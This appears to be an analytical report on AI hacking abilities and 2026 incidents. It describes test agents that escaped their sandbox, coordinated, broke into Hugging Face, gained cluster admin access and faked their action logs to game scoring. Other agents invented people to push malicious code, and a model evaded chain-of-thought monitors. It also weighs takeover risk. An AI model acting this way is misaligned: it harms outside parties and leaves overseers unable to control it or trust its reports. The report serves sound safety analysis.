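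AISI also measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, based on how long the tasks take humans. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The previous November, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. At the newer rate, the tasks become almost six times as long in a year, rather than nearly three times. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI can't say by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

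These networks were easier targets than most real ones because they were small, nobody was defending them, and the agent started with access to the network. The agent also wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Such a system is closer to what the October poll asked about, when 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking "secure computer systems".

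On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In tests led by outside or in-house experts (OpenAI does not distinguish them), Astra broke through the protections of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

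OpenAI was rating its own model, partly with private tests that outsiders can't repeat, and a company may like to advertise how powerful its product is. The rating is probably more than advertising, though, because it led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and limit access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

Such restrictions don't keep similar abilities from criminals for long. AISI found that a leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models on hacking by 4 to 7 months. If that gap holds, defenders have about half a year before attackers can use a comparable model without a company monitoring them.

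It is much less clear how often criminals use these abilities. Computer Weekly reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found malicious use hard to assess because nobody collects systematic data on how common or severe it is. The public believes criminals will use AI to hack, and the tests give good evidence that AI is capable of this, but they don't show how likely any one person is to become a victim.

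### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents got into the systems of a real company with real defences in July 2026. The company, Hugging Face, hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, to find out how dangerous they were. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but agents found weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems, got online, and left messages for one another on an improvised message board. From 11 to 13 July, they attacked Hugging Face without any person directing them to.

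OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

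Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's automatic scoring system worked. Early reports said the agents were looking for the answers to their exercises, but they had already worked out how to produce those by cheating. The agents wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check whether they had solved the exercises in the intended way.

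Impossible exercises seem to have been an important cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22%), but these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board during the attack. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up and that some tried riskier things the longer they worked.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One stopped because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Others called the attack unethical and left. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and that over 90% of them joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never took part in the board. If it launched at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the total.

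The attack also compromised data. The agents obtained log-in details and what OpenAI calls limited private data, and some copied private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected. People who tell pollsters that AI threatens their privacy are probably thinking of more personal data, such as their messages or medical records, and this incident is weak evidence about the risk to that data.

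### Did OpenAI lose control?

A team at OpenAI had already noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. The people who dealt with a system failure in early July did not understand how important this was. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July, agents had made a new board. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

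This was a loss of control in the broad sense, because OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any time but didn't understand what was going on. The incident doesn't meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI regained control fairly quickly after the alarm. It began stopping the tests the same day, connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and locked away the model mainly responsible.

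The agents were also working with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's customers get. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems during the exercises could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These findings are good reason not to expect the same behaviour from an ordinary chatbot. But OpenAI made both calculations after the event, when it knew what to look for.

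The outside investigation is a useful check on OpenAI's account, although it was not fully independent. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say this took out nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They had six days at OpenAI's offices, could not question the main model, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The report is therefore stronger evidence about what the agents under investigation did to Hugging Face than about how well OpenAI could have stopped them.

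### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

A second well-documented case comes from AISI itself. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system on which it was testing AI agents. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the test, a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet:

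| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm, though it says several came close.

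The table suggests that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 21% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but these are poor estimates of how often either model would do so elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind, so one unusual run could have led to several others.

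AISI had also made the behaviour easier. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It did not tell them to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also misbehaved when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

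Unlike in the OpenAI incident, no agent escaped from its test environment. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alarm, but the activity had started on 25 July, about three days before anyone noticed. AISI doesn't yet know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional exercise. The answer matters for judging the model's intentions, though it would have mattered less to the project's users if the code had got through.

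Other tests have found similar behaviour in models from more than one developer. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation found further attempts to break into outside systems, some of them successful. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents, across all major AI companies, in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions.

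Counts from everyday use are harder to interpret. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary on its incident monitor, gives over 300 reported incidents in July, nearly double June's figure. The count comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI funds. It includes AI systems that lied or ignored instructions, so most of the incidents may not resemble a break-in. More people may have been using AI agents, and the news about Hugging Face may have made people more likely to report misbehavior. Without knowing how many tasks agents carried out each month, we can't tell whether they became less obedient.

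### From a break-in to a takeover

None of these incidents was a takeover, or close to one. People stopped the agents, and the owners regained control of the systems the agents had entered. Experts disagree about whether the incidents make a future takeover more likely.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that AI systems could not yet cause a lasting loss of control. One reason, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, was that agents could not act on their own for long enough, although the length of time they could do so was growing rapidly. The safety report also found too little evidence to determine whether today's abilities would develop into such a danger. According to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals, experts' views on the likelihood of a loss of control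 varied greatly, and some considered it implausible.

That assessment came five months before the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents worked together for several days. A later review from August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), still describes assessing this risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Researchers have studied abilities that a takeover might require, such as a system copying itself to other computers or resisting being switched off. These studies show that systems have some of these abilities, but not that any current system could combine them and escape control permanently.

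Some of the parts are improving. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models quickly got better at copying themselves in AISI's tests. The July agents added evidence about two other parts, cooperation and concealment. They divided up work, and some sought access and log-in details that would help the group instead of their own exercise. In at least 96 of about 1,300 records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had faked part of the log of their actions. People who oversee AI agents rely on such logs.

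OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. The agents took over computers, recruited one another and tampered with records while pursuing a good score. A more capable system with an equally ordinary goal might do the same things on a larger scale and be harder to stop, so the case for taking the incident this seriously doesn't depend on the agents having sought power.

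Other experts see something more limited. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier again calls such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher did not intend. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated reason for tampering with logs was always to fool the scoring system, never to fool people. Entering an unwatched system is also very different in practice from keeping control of it while its owners try to remove you. The agents did return after OpenAI rebuilt the system they had been using, but OpenAI did not yet know what it was dealing with.

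Two experts can therefore accept every fact about the break-in and still disagree about how much it raises the risk of takeover. As an example with invented numbers, suppose both put the chance of takeover at 3% before July, which is odds of 3 to 97. One thinks such a break-in was five times as likely in a world heading for takeover as in a world that is not. She multiplies the odds by five, to 15 to 97, and now puts the chance at about 13%. The other thinks any capable agent would cheat if given an impossible exercise and weak safeguards, so he considers the break-in only 1.1 times as likely in a world heading for takeover. His estimate rises to 3.3%.

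### Developers' ratings of their own models

Much of the newest evidence about whether AI systems will stay within their limits comes from the companies that sell them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of Astra on 3 September, rates Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that Astra more reliably does what its developers and users intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

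OpenAI also built a test from the hardest ExploitGym exercises, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its normal safeguards off, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

According to the same overview, however, Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading this reasoning, and Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI stresses that this happened mostly in tests that asked for evasion. Still, warnings could have fallen partly because Astra's reasoning reveals less. The test with tempting targets is better evidence than the fall in warnings because it measured what Astra did.

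A perfect score in a test can also make a model look safer than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some models can tell when someone is testing them, and a model that recognises a trap may avoid it but still misbehave elsewhere. Even if Astra did not recognise that it was being tested, a perfect score would not prove that it never misbehaves. A model that attacked surrounding systems 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 tests without an attack. If a company ran 20,000 agents with that tendency, about 600 would attack, nearly as many as attacked Hugging Face.
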